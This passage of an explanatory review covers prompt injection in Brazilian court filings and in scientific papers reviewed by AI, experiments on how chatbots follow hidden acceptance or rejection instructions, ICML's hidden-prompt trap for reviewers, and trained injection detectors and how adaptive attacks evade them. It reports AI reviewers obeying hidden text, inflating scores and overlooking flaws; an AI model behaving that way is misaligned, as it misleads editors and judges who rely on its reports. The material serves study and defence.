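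In September the problem reached the Supreme Federal Court. *Zanin manda investigar uso de IA para burlar sistema do STF* (Agência Brasil, 2026) reports that Justice Cristiano Zanin ordered an investigation after a tool built by the court's IT department to spot malicious interference detected an attempt. On 25 September, *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reported that Zanin and Justice Alexandre de Moraes had voted to fine a lawyer in the court's first prompt injection case. The lawyer admitted the tactic and said that "anguish" had driven him to it. Zanin denied using AI to prepare his votes; if that is true, the instruction could not have influenced them. On 1 October, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported that Moraes had fined a lawyer R$5,000 for prompt injection. The lawyer's client was accused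 over the attacks of 8 January 2023 on Brazil's seat of government.

The one published count comes from the Superior Court of Justice, the highest court for most non-constitutional questions of federal law. *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais* (Bonin, 2026) reported on 11 November that the court had found hidden commands in at least 40 filings. The count shows that the practice extends well beyond a few lawyers who made the news, though it does not cover Galileu, which belongs to the labour courts.

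Neither the count nor the individual cases show what share of hidden commands the courts catch. Courts can report only the attempts they notice, and a command that worked would leave behind an ordinary-looking summary. The Superior Court of Justice's 40 detections would imply about two missed commands if it catches 95% of them, and 360 if it catches 10%. The headline of Tavares's report quotes someone calling the known cases "just the tip of the iceberg". That may be right, but nobody has measured how many commands go undetected.

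The known cases probably also lean towards clumsy attempts. Sagin notes that white text on a white background is the simplest and best-documented way to hide an instruction, and the Parauapebas sentence even misspelled its opening word. A detector that catches clumsy attempts is useful, since a lawyer with little technical skill can make such an attempt in a minute, but its success there is little evidence that it would catch a more careful opponent.

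To estimate recall, the share of hidden instructions its system catches, a court must know in advance which files contain them. It could plant instructions in test filings and count how many the system caught, then run a large set of clean filings through it to count the false alarms. The CNJ proposes a similar audit protocol, which feeds test petitions, PDFs and images with concealed text through the whole process. It warns that very brief tests can create a false sense of security, and calls for varied scenarios and repeated checks. But red-teaming (deliberate attacks by testers) and adaptive tests belong to the last of its three tiers, so many courts may rely on these detectors for some time before anyone knows how much they miss.

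## Hidden prompts in scientific papers reviewed by AI

In peer review, researchers read a paper by others in their field and advise a journal or conference on whether to accept it. When a reviewer uses a language model for this, the model acts as an auditor, and the paper is untrusted content because its authors want a good review. The targets in the Brazilian cases included tools that summarised filings for a judge, whereas an AI reviewer gives its own opinion, so an author can try to dictate that opinion.

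### Eighteen preprints

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions for AI reviewers in 17 papers on arXiv, a public server where authors post their work, often before peer review. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched arXiv for such papers and counted 18. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three supplied an outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. The same searches on four preprint servers used by other fields found no such papers.

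Lin treats 18 as a minimum. An author can hide an instruction in the copy sent to a conference, which outsiders usually cannot inspect, and leave it out of the public version.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI. This defence has some merit, because hidden instructions don't affect reviewers who read the paper themselves, and many publishers forbid reviewers from using AI. Of the 100 leading medical journals, 46 banned AI in peer review, 32 allowed limited use and 22 gave no guidance.

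Lin replies that a real trap would expose the use of AI without benefiting the author, for instance by making the model write about something out of place. All 18 papers contained instructions to treat them favourably. Such instructions would also have made poor traps, because a glowing review from a chatbot looks much like one from a person, and an author who receives one has little reason to complain.

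Lin calls the practice "questionable", a category short of outright misconduct, partly because the near-identical wording of the prompts suggests that authors copied it from each other. Conferences have been harsher. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, classed hidden instructions as research misconduct for 2026. ICML listed prompt injection among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections", in which papers are rejected without a completed review.

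### Higher scores and missed flaws

*Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026) measured both how AI models judged a paper and whether they found its errors. The researchers made four versions of a urology paper, one sound and three with flaws planted in the methods, results or discussion. Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini reviewed the versions with and without a hidden recommendation to accept, 30 times in each condition.

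The hidden text raised Gemini's average score from 2.5 to 5.0 on a five-point scale, GPT-4o mini's from 3.1 to 4.9 and Claude's from 4.0 to 5.0. Recommendations to accept rose from 0% to nearly 100% for all three. When told to be strict, Claude and Gemini still recommended acceptance every time. With the same instruction, GPT-4o mini recommended accepting almost nothing, but it recommended only minor revisions for every version, and the hidden text still raised its scores.

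The models also missed more of the flaws when the paper contained an injection. When the methods were faulty, the share of reviews that identified every planted flaw fell from 56% to 26%. When the results were faulty, the share that found at least one fell from 74% to 62%. Even without an injection, the models found all the flaws in the results or discussion less than 0.5% of the time.

The study's 2025 preprint, *Invisible Text Injection*, also included a condition in which the user told the model to reject the paper. The hidden text then no longer raised scores significantly, but it still made the model worse at detecting flaws. An editor who ignores an AI reviewer's score and reads only its list of problems can therefore still be misled, because the list may omit flaws. The experiment used one base paper and three small models that are now old, so its percentages are a poor guide to current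 systems.

*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used a much larger sample of 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR in 2024. Ten models rated each paper with favourable, unfavourable and no injected text. Keuper counted any rating of "borderline accept" or better as an acceptance, and 43% of the original human ratings met that standard.

Many of the models were lenient before any attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94% of the papers and Mistral Medium 99%, although their instructions said that the conference accepted fewer than 25%. Injecting favourable text could hardly raise these rates, so the effect of unfavourable text is a better measure of how much control the injection had. Unfavourable text cut both models' acceptance rates to zero. GPT-5-mini, which had been closer to the human reviewers at 54%, accepted 100% of the papers with favourable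 text and 0% with unfavourable text.

Three open models (versions of DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3) barely reacted to either text. But more than half of their ratings were numbers that are not on the ICLR scale they had been told to use. Keuper suspects that they resisted the injection because they were bad at following instructions in general, which would also make them less suitable as reviewers.

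*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* tested whether chatbots a reviewer might use would follow hidden instructions, in 5,600 trials on NeurIPS and ICLR papers published before November 2022. ChatGPT followed them in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%.

### Noticing the text and obeying it anyway

Some assistants in Howard's quiz experiment had flagged hidden text. Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, tested whether a warning would be enough to protect a review, using 180 medical manuscripts and four chatbots. Each chatbot first reviewed a clean copy. The team then hid an instruction to reach the opposite verdict and asked again, first with the same request and then with one that told the chatbot to disregard and report any recommendation inside the manuscript.

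| Chatbot | Changed its verdict, no warning | Changed its verdict, with warning | Noticed the hidden text, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 39% | 99% |

Overall, the verdict changed in 84% of cases without the warning and 77% with it. DeepSeek reported the hidden text in most manuscripts and changed its verdict in nearly all of them.

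The overall figures mostly reflect cases where the hidden text asked for a rejection, which no author would want. The chatbots had initially accepted 643 of the 720 cases, and the hidden text asked for a rejection in all of those. In the 77 cases that began as rejections, the hidden text produced an acceptance 75% of the time without the warning and 40% with it. The warning therefore helped considerably against the attack that authors have a motive to make, though 77 cases is a small sample and 40% is still far too high. Among the papers first accepted, the warning made little difference (86% against 81%). Some of those changes may not have been obedience, because a chatbot that noticed the text and marked the paper down for cheating would also count as having changed its verdict. Each chatbot gave only one verdict per condition, so ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some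 of the changes.

### Which models resist

The benchmark by Li and colleagues, published in May 2026, covers newer models. Twelve models reviewed 898 papers from NeurIPS and ICLR, with and without one hidden request for a positive review. The table shows results for eight of these models, pooled across three conferences. It gives how often the injection raised the score to 8 or more out of 10, among papers the model had originally scored below 8.

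| Model | Version from | Lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 67% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 71% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 56% |

OpenAI's models became much more resistant to hidden prompts between 2024 and 2026, while Google's smaller models did not improve. A model's maker predicted its resistance better than its age did. GPT-5.4 scored about nine in ten papers below 8 even without an attack, so its scores often had more room to rise. But the hidden prompt raised the score at all for only 9.5% of those papers, which suggests real resistance.

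That resistance may be specific to the attack. GPT-5-mini looks robust in this benchmark, yet Keuper got it to accept every paper. The two studies used different acceptance thresholds, with Keuper counting a 6 as an acceptance, but that explains only part of the gap, because most of GPT-5-mini's scores in the benchmark did not rise at all. The studies also used different hidden instructions and gave the papers to the model in different ways.

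Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, found the same unevenness within a single model. They tried four hidden prompts from real preprints on 100 ICLR submissions. GPT-5's average rating, 5.73 without an attack, rose by 0.05 to 1.24 points depending on the prompt. They then had a language model refine the hidden text over up to three rounds, using a simulated reviewer's scores as feedback. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating from 7.03 to 9.84 and DeepSeek's from 7.06 to 10, but GPT-5's only to 6.99. On ICLR's scale, though, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above it, so even GPT-5's rise is enough to lift a borderline paper's rating over the threshold.

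### Asking the reviewer to search for attacks

Zhou and colleagues also tested a defence, using DeepSeek as the reviewer. Before scoring a paper, the model had to search it for manipulative instructions and copy out any it found. The team used the strongest hidden prompts from the refinement experiment, and the model detected 99 out of 100. The average score fell from 10.00 to 7.27, close to the 7.06 the papers had received without an attack.

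The average does not show how far off some scores were. Twenty-five papers still scored more than 1.5 points above their normal rating, and 17 scored more than 1.5 points below it, perhaps because the model overcorrected. All 100 papers contained an injection, so the 99% detection rate does not measure false alarms on papers without one.

The defence then did badly against an adaptive attack, in which another language model was told that the reviewer screened for injections and wrote new hidden text to avoid detection. The attacker had no feedback from the reviewer and no chance to revise. Detection fell from 99% to 24%, and the average score rose to 8.11. Thirty papers gained more than 1.5 points, including five in which the reviewer had detected the attack. A determined author could do more, for example by testing several drafts against a chatbot before submitting.

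Converting or screening a paper before an AI reviews it seems more reliable than asking the AI to be suspicious. Keuper gave the same text-recognition tool a PDF containing hidden text and an image of the same page. The tool passed on the hidden text only from the PDF. Lin recommends that journals screen incoming papers with the kind of comparison PhantomLint makes. Neither measure would stop a paper rewritten to please AI reviewers without including any instruction.

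### An official AI reviewer at AAAI-26

In the autumn of 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence used AI to review papers submitted to its AAAI-26 conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in the main track's full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. An OpenAI model examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance, and could run code and search the web in some of them. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. Another automated check looked for problems in the final version, and people inspected the serious ones. The reviews took less than a day to produce and cost under a dollar per paper.

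The organisers protected against hidden prompts mainly by giving the AI reviewer little power. It issued no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer, so an author could not use it to obtain the inflated ratings seen in the experiments. This fits the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to limit what a system that can be confused is able to do.

According to AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System*, the organisers also used AI-based and conventional checks to look for adversarial attacks in the papers, and had tested the system against known attacks. The overview gives no detection rate, and known attacks are easier to defend against than new ones, as the experiment with DeepSeek showed. The system converted each PDF with text-recognition software, which might have left out hidden text. But the model received the original PDF as well, so hidden text could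 still have reached it.

Withholding the score does not keep the system from missing flaws. Biswas and colleagues measured the system's recall by planting 783 errors in copies of papers from the previous year's conference. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model that wrote its review from a single prompt. They did not add hidden instructions along with the errors, so the test does not show how far such instructions would reduce recall.

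Human readers made it hard for a manipulated AI review to get a paper accepted by itself. In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, including detecting technical errors. Yet only 14% of the reviewers and senior committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper, and 49% thought it had missed points a human reviewer would probably have caught.

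### Organisers who hide prompts of their own

Conference organisers can detect reviewers who use AI by exploiting the same weakness that lets authors steer an AI reviewer, as ICML 2026 did on a large scale. The conference had divided its reviewers between two policies. Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing, while Policy B allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review but not for judging the work. Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said they would accept either policy.

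Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) describe the check in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*. The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases and drew two at random for each submitted paper. They hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a Policy A review contained both phrases, a person read it to check that the reviewer had not just noticed the hidden text and mentioned it.

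The check flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted these reviews. It also removed 51 reviewers who had used language models in more than half of their reviews, and deleted their other reviews. Many of the 506 were "reciprocal reviewers", who review in connection with a paper of their own. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, from 398 of these reciprocal reviewers. The first version of the announcement linked the papers to all 506 reviewers, and the organisers corrected it on 26 March. The rejections also affected co-authors, whether or not they knew how the reviews had been written.

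With penalties this severe, false accusations matter a great deal. ICML did not use general detectors of AI-written text, which can mistake human prose for a machine's. The random draw gives much stronger protection. Suppose a person's review happens to contain k of the N phrases in the dictionary. The chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among them is

k(k − 1) / N(N − 1)

With k = 10 and N = 170,000, this is about 3 in a billion. If 795 reviews were 1% of the total, there were roughly 80,000 reviews. Even if every one contained ten dictionary phrases, the expected number of accidental matches would be about 0.00025. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at 0.0001.

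The calculation does not depend on how people write, because the organisers supply the randomness. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, Rao, Kumar and colleagues tested the underlying method on a mix of watermarked AI reviews and 38,050 ICLR reviews that they treated as human-written. They found no false positives.

Recall is much less certain. Before the submission deadline, most leading models followed ICML's hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But reviewers could remove the instruction, rewrite the model's answer or avoid uploading the PDF, and the method was public for nearly the whole review period. Agarwal and colleagues accept that they may have caught only the most careless cases. *Detecting LLM-generated peer reviews*, the full paper on the method, cites an estimate that AI assisted at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews. The gap between that figure and ICML's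 1% does not measure how many cases ICML missed, because the ICLR reviewers had not signed up to Policy A.

The 80% figure also suggests that newer models have not learned to ignore hidden text. ICML asked only for two harmless phrases, and a model trained to resist demands for a good score may still comply with that request. If models learn to ignore all hidden text, it will stop working both for authors trying to manipulate AI reviewers and for organisers trying to catch reviewers who use AI.

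For 2026, ICLR instead required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for what it produced. This policy relies on honesty, and ICML's organisers had found that some reviewers were not honest.

### Objections about trust

NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid prompts in the papers it sent out for review in 2026. Its rules allow reviewers to use chatbots for background research but not to upload papers, which are confidential. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a less friendly reaction. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, argued that a trap that presumes bad faith "corrodes the relationship the whole system depends on". Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, thought such traps put too much blame on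 reviewers and would not fix the larger problems of peer review.

Auer's experience also shows that the method can harm innocent authors. He sometimes converts papers to Word documents to review them, which made some of the hidden prompts visible. When he saw one in a paper, he assumed its authors had planted it and rejected the paper, then reversed his decision after finding another prompt in a second paper. Some reviewers may never have discovered this kind of mistake. The organising committee said that it had told reviewers who reported a prompt not to penalise the paper, but this does not help when a reviewer marks a paper down without reporting the prompt.

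Nihar Shah, the scientific integrity chair of ICML 2026, who co-authored the detection method, defends hidden prompts as workable and reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews pasted from AI. He shared the method with the NeurIPS team. The NeurIPS committee told The Transmitter that it could not discuss its prompts in detail without making them less effective. The Transmitter's article gives no count of the reviewers caught.

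NeurIPS may lack ICML's protection against false accusations. Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed, and the telltale phrases The Transmitter reports are ordinary enough for a person to write. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, a match would be much weaker evidence of AI use than a match with one of ICML's random pairs. The committee may have had other safeguards it did not disclose.

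### Whether imperfect detection can help

The economist Joshua Gans argues that catching more manipulation is not always better. His theoretical paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025), models authors and referees (reviewers) who each act in their own interest. AI reviews take little effort, so referees are tempted to delegate the whole job. Authors can hide instructions in their papers, and the system detects these with some probability.

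In Gans's model, if AI reviews are poor and referees delegate everything, publication reveals little about a paper's quality, and the review system collapses. If authors can hide instructions in their papers but face a moderate chance of detection, only those with weak papers take the risk. A detected instruction is therefore evidence about the paper as well as its author. Referees respond to the threat of manipulation by reading some papers themselves instead of delegating everything to AI, and the system can survive.

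The benefit depends on AI reviews being poor. Gans finds that when they are of medium or high quality, strong detection is best because it makes relying on AI reviews alone efficient. Better detection can therefore help or harm, depending on the quality of the AI reviews.

The argument also holds only if weak authors are the ones who cheat. Lin's 18 preprints offer little support for this, since the repeated templates look more like a habit that spread among colleagues than a calculation about each paper's chances. The condition about quality also looks doubtful, because AAAI's participants preferred the AI reviews on most criteria, and Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.64 between GPT-5's ratings and those of human reviewers when there was no attack. If AI reviews are already that good, strong detection is the better policy under Gans's own model. A conference that can catch referees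 who delegate their reviews to AI, as ICML did, also does not need dishonest authors to make referees read the papers themselves.

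## Trained detectors that look for injected instructions

A dedicated injection detector estimates whether someone has planted an instruction in a piece of text, such as an email or a web page. It does only this, whereas the AI reviewers that searched for hidden prompts also had to assess a paper. A detector can also catch instructions in plain view, which PhantomLint deliberately does not flag.

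Developers build these detectors in three main ways. Some use labelled examples to train a small classifier, a model that outputs a category. Others prompt a general language model to find the injected text. A third group passes the text through a language model and reads the model's internal activity without having it write anything.

### Prompt Guard 2: a small classifier

Meta announced Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of security tools (The Hacker News, 2025). The larger of its two versions has 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), about a hundredth as many as a small chatbot. It accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, or fewer than 400 words of English, so developers have to split longer documents into segments and check each one.

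According to its model card, Meta built *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* from a Microsoft language model. Meta trained it on harmless web text, ordinary user requests, known injections and jailbreaks, synthetic injections, and attacks that testers had tried on earlier versions. The training also included a penalty meant to reduce false alarms on harmless text unlike the training examples.

The classifier labels each segment "benign" or "malicious", whichever it rates more likely. A developer can also use the underlying score, which runs from 0 to 1. In Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* guide, an example greeting scores 0.001 and an example of a blatant attack scores 1.000.

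"Malicious" here covers only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would do harm or succeed. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might lead a model to follow an unintended instruction, but Meta dropped that label as "too broad to be useful". Prompt Guard 2 is therefore not designed to catch an extra instruction that overrides nothing, such as the hidden sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz.

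Meta reports 97.5% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, up from 21.2% for the first version. The private test set consisted of English jailbreaks, which users type in directly, so the result is weak evidence of how well the detector finds instructions planted in documents. The result also depends on a score threshold chosen to flag 1% of the harmless test prompts, and a developer who relies on the default labels may get different rates.

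Splitting documents also makes false alarms more likely. A document of 10,000 tokens splits into about 20 segments. If each had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 18% of harmless documents of that length would trigger at least one.

AgentDojo is a more relevant test for indirect injection. In it, AI agents use tools to do banking, travel and office tasks while attackers plant instructions in the data the agents retrieve. Meta reports that Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2% of these attacks at a setting that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%.

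The main advantage of a small classifier is that it is fast and cheap to run. Checking a full segment takes 92 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre chip, and the smaller version takes 19 milliseconds. Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* page lists a price of $0.04 per million tokens. At that price, an organisation could screen 10,000 documents of 10,000 tokens each for about $4.

### PromptArmor: asking a general model

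*PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the approach that Armstrong and Gorman tried with ChatGPT, but with newer models and against injections instead of jailbreaks. When one of an agent's tools fetches material, a general language model checks it for injected instructions before the agent reads it. If the model finds any, it copies out the injected text. Ordinary software then finds that text in the original, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes it, and the agent receives the rest.

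PromptArmor needs no training and uses the model's answer directly as its decision. On AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 caught 99.9% of the contaminated material and wrongly flagged 0.6% of the clean material. At least one of four standard attacks succeeded for 55% of the combinations of user task and attacker's goal when there was no defence, and none succeeded with PromptArmor. The agents also completed more of their users' tasks under attack (72%, up from 64%), because deleting the injection let them carry on.

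GPT-4.1 was also the model running the agents. It often obeyed injected instructions while acting as an agent, but found nearly all of them when detection was its only task. So a model that is vulnerable to injection can still be good at detecting it. This result doesn't answer Willison's objection that an attacker can also write instructions for the detector, because the four standard attacks were aimed at the agent.

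Performance depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of the contaminated material until the team added a definition of "prompt injection" to its instructions. It then missed 16%, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. The smallest model tested, Qwen3-0.6B, wrongly flagged 63% of clean material. When it reasoned before answering, it instead missed 76% of the contaminated material. Qwen3-32B had error rates close to zero with or without reasoning.

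### PIShield: reading hidden states

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 numbers. The model predicts the next token from the last token's hidden state, so that state has to combine information from the whole text. A model trained to follow instructions also needs some internal signal that an instruction is present, and a detector can look for that signal.

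Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PIShield*, pass the suspect text through Llama 3.1 8B and take the last token's hidden state, h, from one layer. A linear classifier then computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here w is a list of learned weights, one for each number in h, and b is a learned constant. The term w · h is the sum of the numbers in h, each multiplied by its weight. p is the estimated probability that the text contains an injected instruction. PIShield flags the text if p is above 0.5, which happens exactly when w · h + b is above zero. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but let more attacks through.

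To train the classifier, Zou and colleagues used 20,000 texts, drawn partly from Wikipedia, and inserted instructions into half of them. They left Llama unchanged, trained a classifier on each of its layers, and kept the layer that did best on a separate set of texts. No layer worked well in a version of Llama without instruction training, which supports their explanation of where the signal comes from.

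In the PIShield paper's tests, PIShield took 0.033 seconds per text and PromptArmor took 1.04 seconds. PIShield needs only one pass through the model, while PromptArmor's model has to write an answer.

In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) take the last token's hidden state and a gradient from the same Llama model. The gradient shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make the reply "Sure" more likely, which is a typical start when a model is about to comply. A small neural network combines both measurements to predict whether the text contains an instruction. They trained it on only 200 texts, half of them with inserted instructions.

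The detector was 99.6% accurate on new texts of the kind it had trained on, and 96.9% accurate when both the documents (news articles) and the inserted instructions came from collections it had not trained on. The gradient added little, since the detector reached 96.2% on this harder test with hidden states alone. Computing the gradient also requires a second pass backwards through the model.

Accuracy is hard to use because it combines misses and false alarms into one number. An accuracy of 96.9% on 2,000 texts means 62 errors. If half the texts were clean, as in the training data, the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 6.2%.

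Both detectors look for instructions, whether or not they are malicious. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that PIShield may flag harmless instructions that belong in the text. That could be a serious problem for court petitions and for the many emails that ask the recipient to do something. The five legitimate problems in Howard's quiz are also instructions, like the hidden sixth. PIShield's low false-positive rate comes from tests on public question-answering and reading datasets, and the rate could be much higher for an ordinary inbox.

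### The same detectors on different tests

Zou and colleagues compared PIShield with eight other detectors. They measured false positives on six collections of clean text and recall on eight collections containing attacks. The table gives averages for six of the nine detectors. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard are small classifiers like Prompt Guard, while DataSentinel is a language model trained for detection.

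| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 98.6% | 0.5% | 0.033 |
| Prompt Guard | 91.3% | 40.3% | 0.012 |
| DataSentinel | 89.6% | 33.6% | 0.753 |
| PromptArmor | 54.1% | 1.3% | 1.044 |
| PIGuard | 29.8% | 0.7% | 0.013 |
| ProtectAI | 24.1% | 10.1% | 0.012 |

PromptArmor's recall is far below the figure its developers reported. The two results could both be correct, because the attacks were different and PromptArmor's performance depends on the model it uses. The Prompt Guard result may be for the original version, since the paper cites Meta's documentation from 2024.

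The averages hide how widely each detector's results varied between collections. ProtectAI's detector caught every attack in one collection and none in three others. DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of the clean texts in each of the four collections of short texts, but flagged every clean text in the two collections of long texts. An organisation that tested DataSentinel only on short messages might think it had almost no false alarms, then find it unusable on reports.

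PIShield was much more consistent, missing at most 6% of the attacks in any collection. But its developers chose the collections, and they built most of the attack sets by inserting instructions into ordinary text, much as they did for the training data. Independent tests on real documents would be better evidence.

High scores on one benchmark may therefore reflect a match between the detector and the test. The clean examples may be easier than real documents, or the attacks may resemble those used in training. Detectors also differ in what they count as an injection. Prompt Guard 2 is meant to flag only attempts to override instructions, so it would score lower on a test that counts every inserted instruction as an injection.

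### Shortcuts and harmless text

A detector trained on examples learns whatever best separates harmful ones from harmless ones. If a word appears in most attacks but rarely in harmless text, the detector can score well by reacting to that word. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, published in January 2026, tested for three such shortcuts, based on a passage's position, particular words and unfamiliar topics. In the position test, Li and colleagues found that working models trained to resist injection often refused a harmless question because it came second.

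Li and colleagues also ran the word test on five stand-alone detectors. They used 3,978 ordinary harmless prompts, 113 other harmless prompts that each contained three words common in attacks, and the same 113 prompts with those words removed. The table shows how many prompts each detector flagged.

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with suspicious words | Same prompts, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
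| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

All the flags in this table are false alarms. Removing the suspicious words eliminated most of them for Prompt Guard 2 and more than half for ProtectAI, so those two detectors were reacting to the words. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half the prompts without those words, so something else about the prompts triggered it. The paper reports that a suspicious word can raise false refusals by up to 50%, but that figure compares the first two columns, which contain different prompts. The last two columns give a fairer comparison, and the largest effect there is 30 percentage points.

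Prompt Guard 2 did best, but it flagged 7.4% of ordinary prompts, well above the 1% in Meta's headline result. At that rate, most of its alarms would be false if attacks are rare. FMOPS and Deepset flagged about two-thirds of ordinary prompts, so neither is practical for automatic blocking.

The evidence for the topic shortcut is weaker. After a Mistral model was trained to resist injection, its average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 23% to 12% or 10%, depending on the method. Li and colleagues attribute this to topics missing from the training data, but they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones, so the training may have harmed the model in other ways.

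Li and colleagues suggest training on harmless examples that look like attacks, which might teach a detector not to flag a text just because it contains a suspicious word. They leave open how this would affect its ability to catch real attacks. Reducing false alarms can mean missing many attacks. PIGuard, which its developers designed to reduce over-flagging, wrongly flagged only 0.7% of clean texts in the comparison by Zou and colleagues, but it missed 70% of the attacks.

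### Whether the injection would succeed

Even a correct alarm may be unnecessary if the model doing the user's task would not have followed the injected instruction. Blocking the document then stops the task without preventing any harm. Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *BASIS* that detecting an injection is a separate problem from predicting whether it would succeed, and that most detectors only do the detection.

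An older method called known-answer detection shows how easily the presence of an injection can be confused with its success. It gives a model a secret key to repeat along with the suspect text, and raises an alarm if the model fails to repeat the key. The method separated clean from contaminated text almost perfectly when Qin and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, a model that is easily hijacked. With Qwen3-8B it did no better than chance, because the model kept repeating the key despite the injections. The method measured whether the attack worked on that model, so the lack of an alarm did not mean the text was clean.

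BASIS answers the questions separately by using the working model's attention heads, components that determine how much the model draws on each earlier token. For each head, it calculates

ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data)

where S_ins is the attention from the last token to the developer's instructions, and S_data is its attention to the untrusted text. A value near 1 means that the head is attending mostly to the instructions, and a value near 0 means that it is attending mostly to the untrusted text.

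BASIS feeds these ratios to two linear classifiers similar to the one in PIShield. The first estimates the probability that a text contains an injection, and the second estimates the probability that an attack would succeed. Qin and colleagues trained the second only on texts containing attacks, after running the working model on each text to see whether it followed the injected instructions. BASIS rejects a text only if both probabilities exceed their thresholds, and it does so before the model starts writing its answer.

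There is good evidence that detecting an injection is a different problem from predicting whether it will work. Given one successful attack and one failed attack, the classifier trained to detect injections gave the successful one a higher score only about 71% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%. The classifier trained to predict success did so 95% of the time. The two classifiers also relied on largely different attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, about 10 heads were enough to detect an injection, while predicting success typically took 100 to 300.

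In one experiment, Qwen3-8B had to judge the sentiment of texts containing 500 attacks. With the simplest instructions, 322 of the attacks failed. Existing detectors would have blocked at least 89% of these, while BASIS blocked 12%, but it also let through 8 of the 178 attacks that worked. With each of the two most protective sets of instructions, all 500 attacks failed and BASIS blocked at most one.

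Results on other tasks were weaker. For translation, averaged over six models, BASIS still blocked 31% of the attacks that would have failed and missed about 8% of those that succeeded. A single classifier trained to predict successful attacks directly did almost as well as the pair, so the benefit comes mainly from predicting success rather than from the two-part design.

BASIS also needs access to the attention heads of the working model, which companies that sell models online generally do not provide. PIShield can use a separate open model because it only has to recognise an instruction.

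Letting a known attack through is reasonable only if "failed" means that the attack had no effect, which is hard to establish. In the experiment by Choi and colleagues, hidden text that no longer raised a paper's scores still made AI reviewers overlook more flaws. BASIS learns from fixed rules about whether the model obeyed, and those rules could miss such a side effect.

How to handle a failed attack also depends on who is using the detector. A court or conference would want to know about a hidden instruction even if its software ignored it, because the attempt is itself misconduct. An email assistant's user mostly wants the email summarised. PromptArmor gives that user another option by deleting the injection and keeping the rest, though a mistaken deletion could remove something important.

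### Adaptive attacks and deployed systems

PromptArmor, PIShield and BASIS were each tested against adaptive attacks by their developers. PromptArmor missed 2.3% of the contaminated material, and PIShield missed at most 2% in any of four collections. BASIS blocked every attack in three of its four tests, but in the fourth, 12 of 50 attacks got past it and succeeded.

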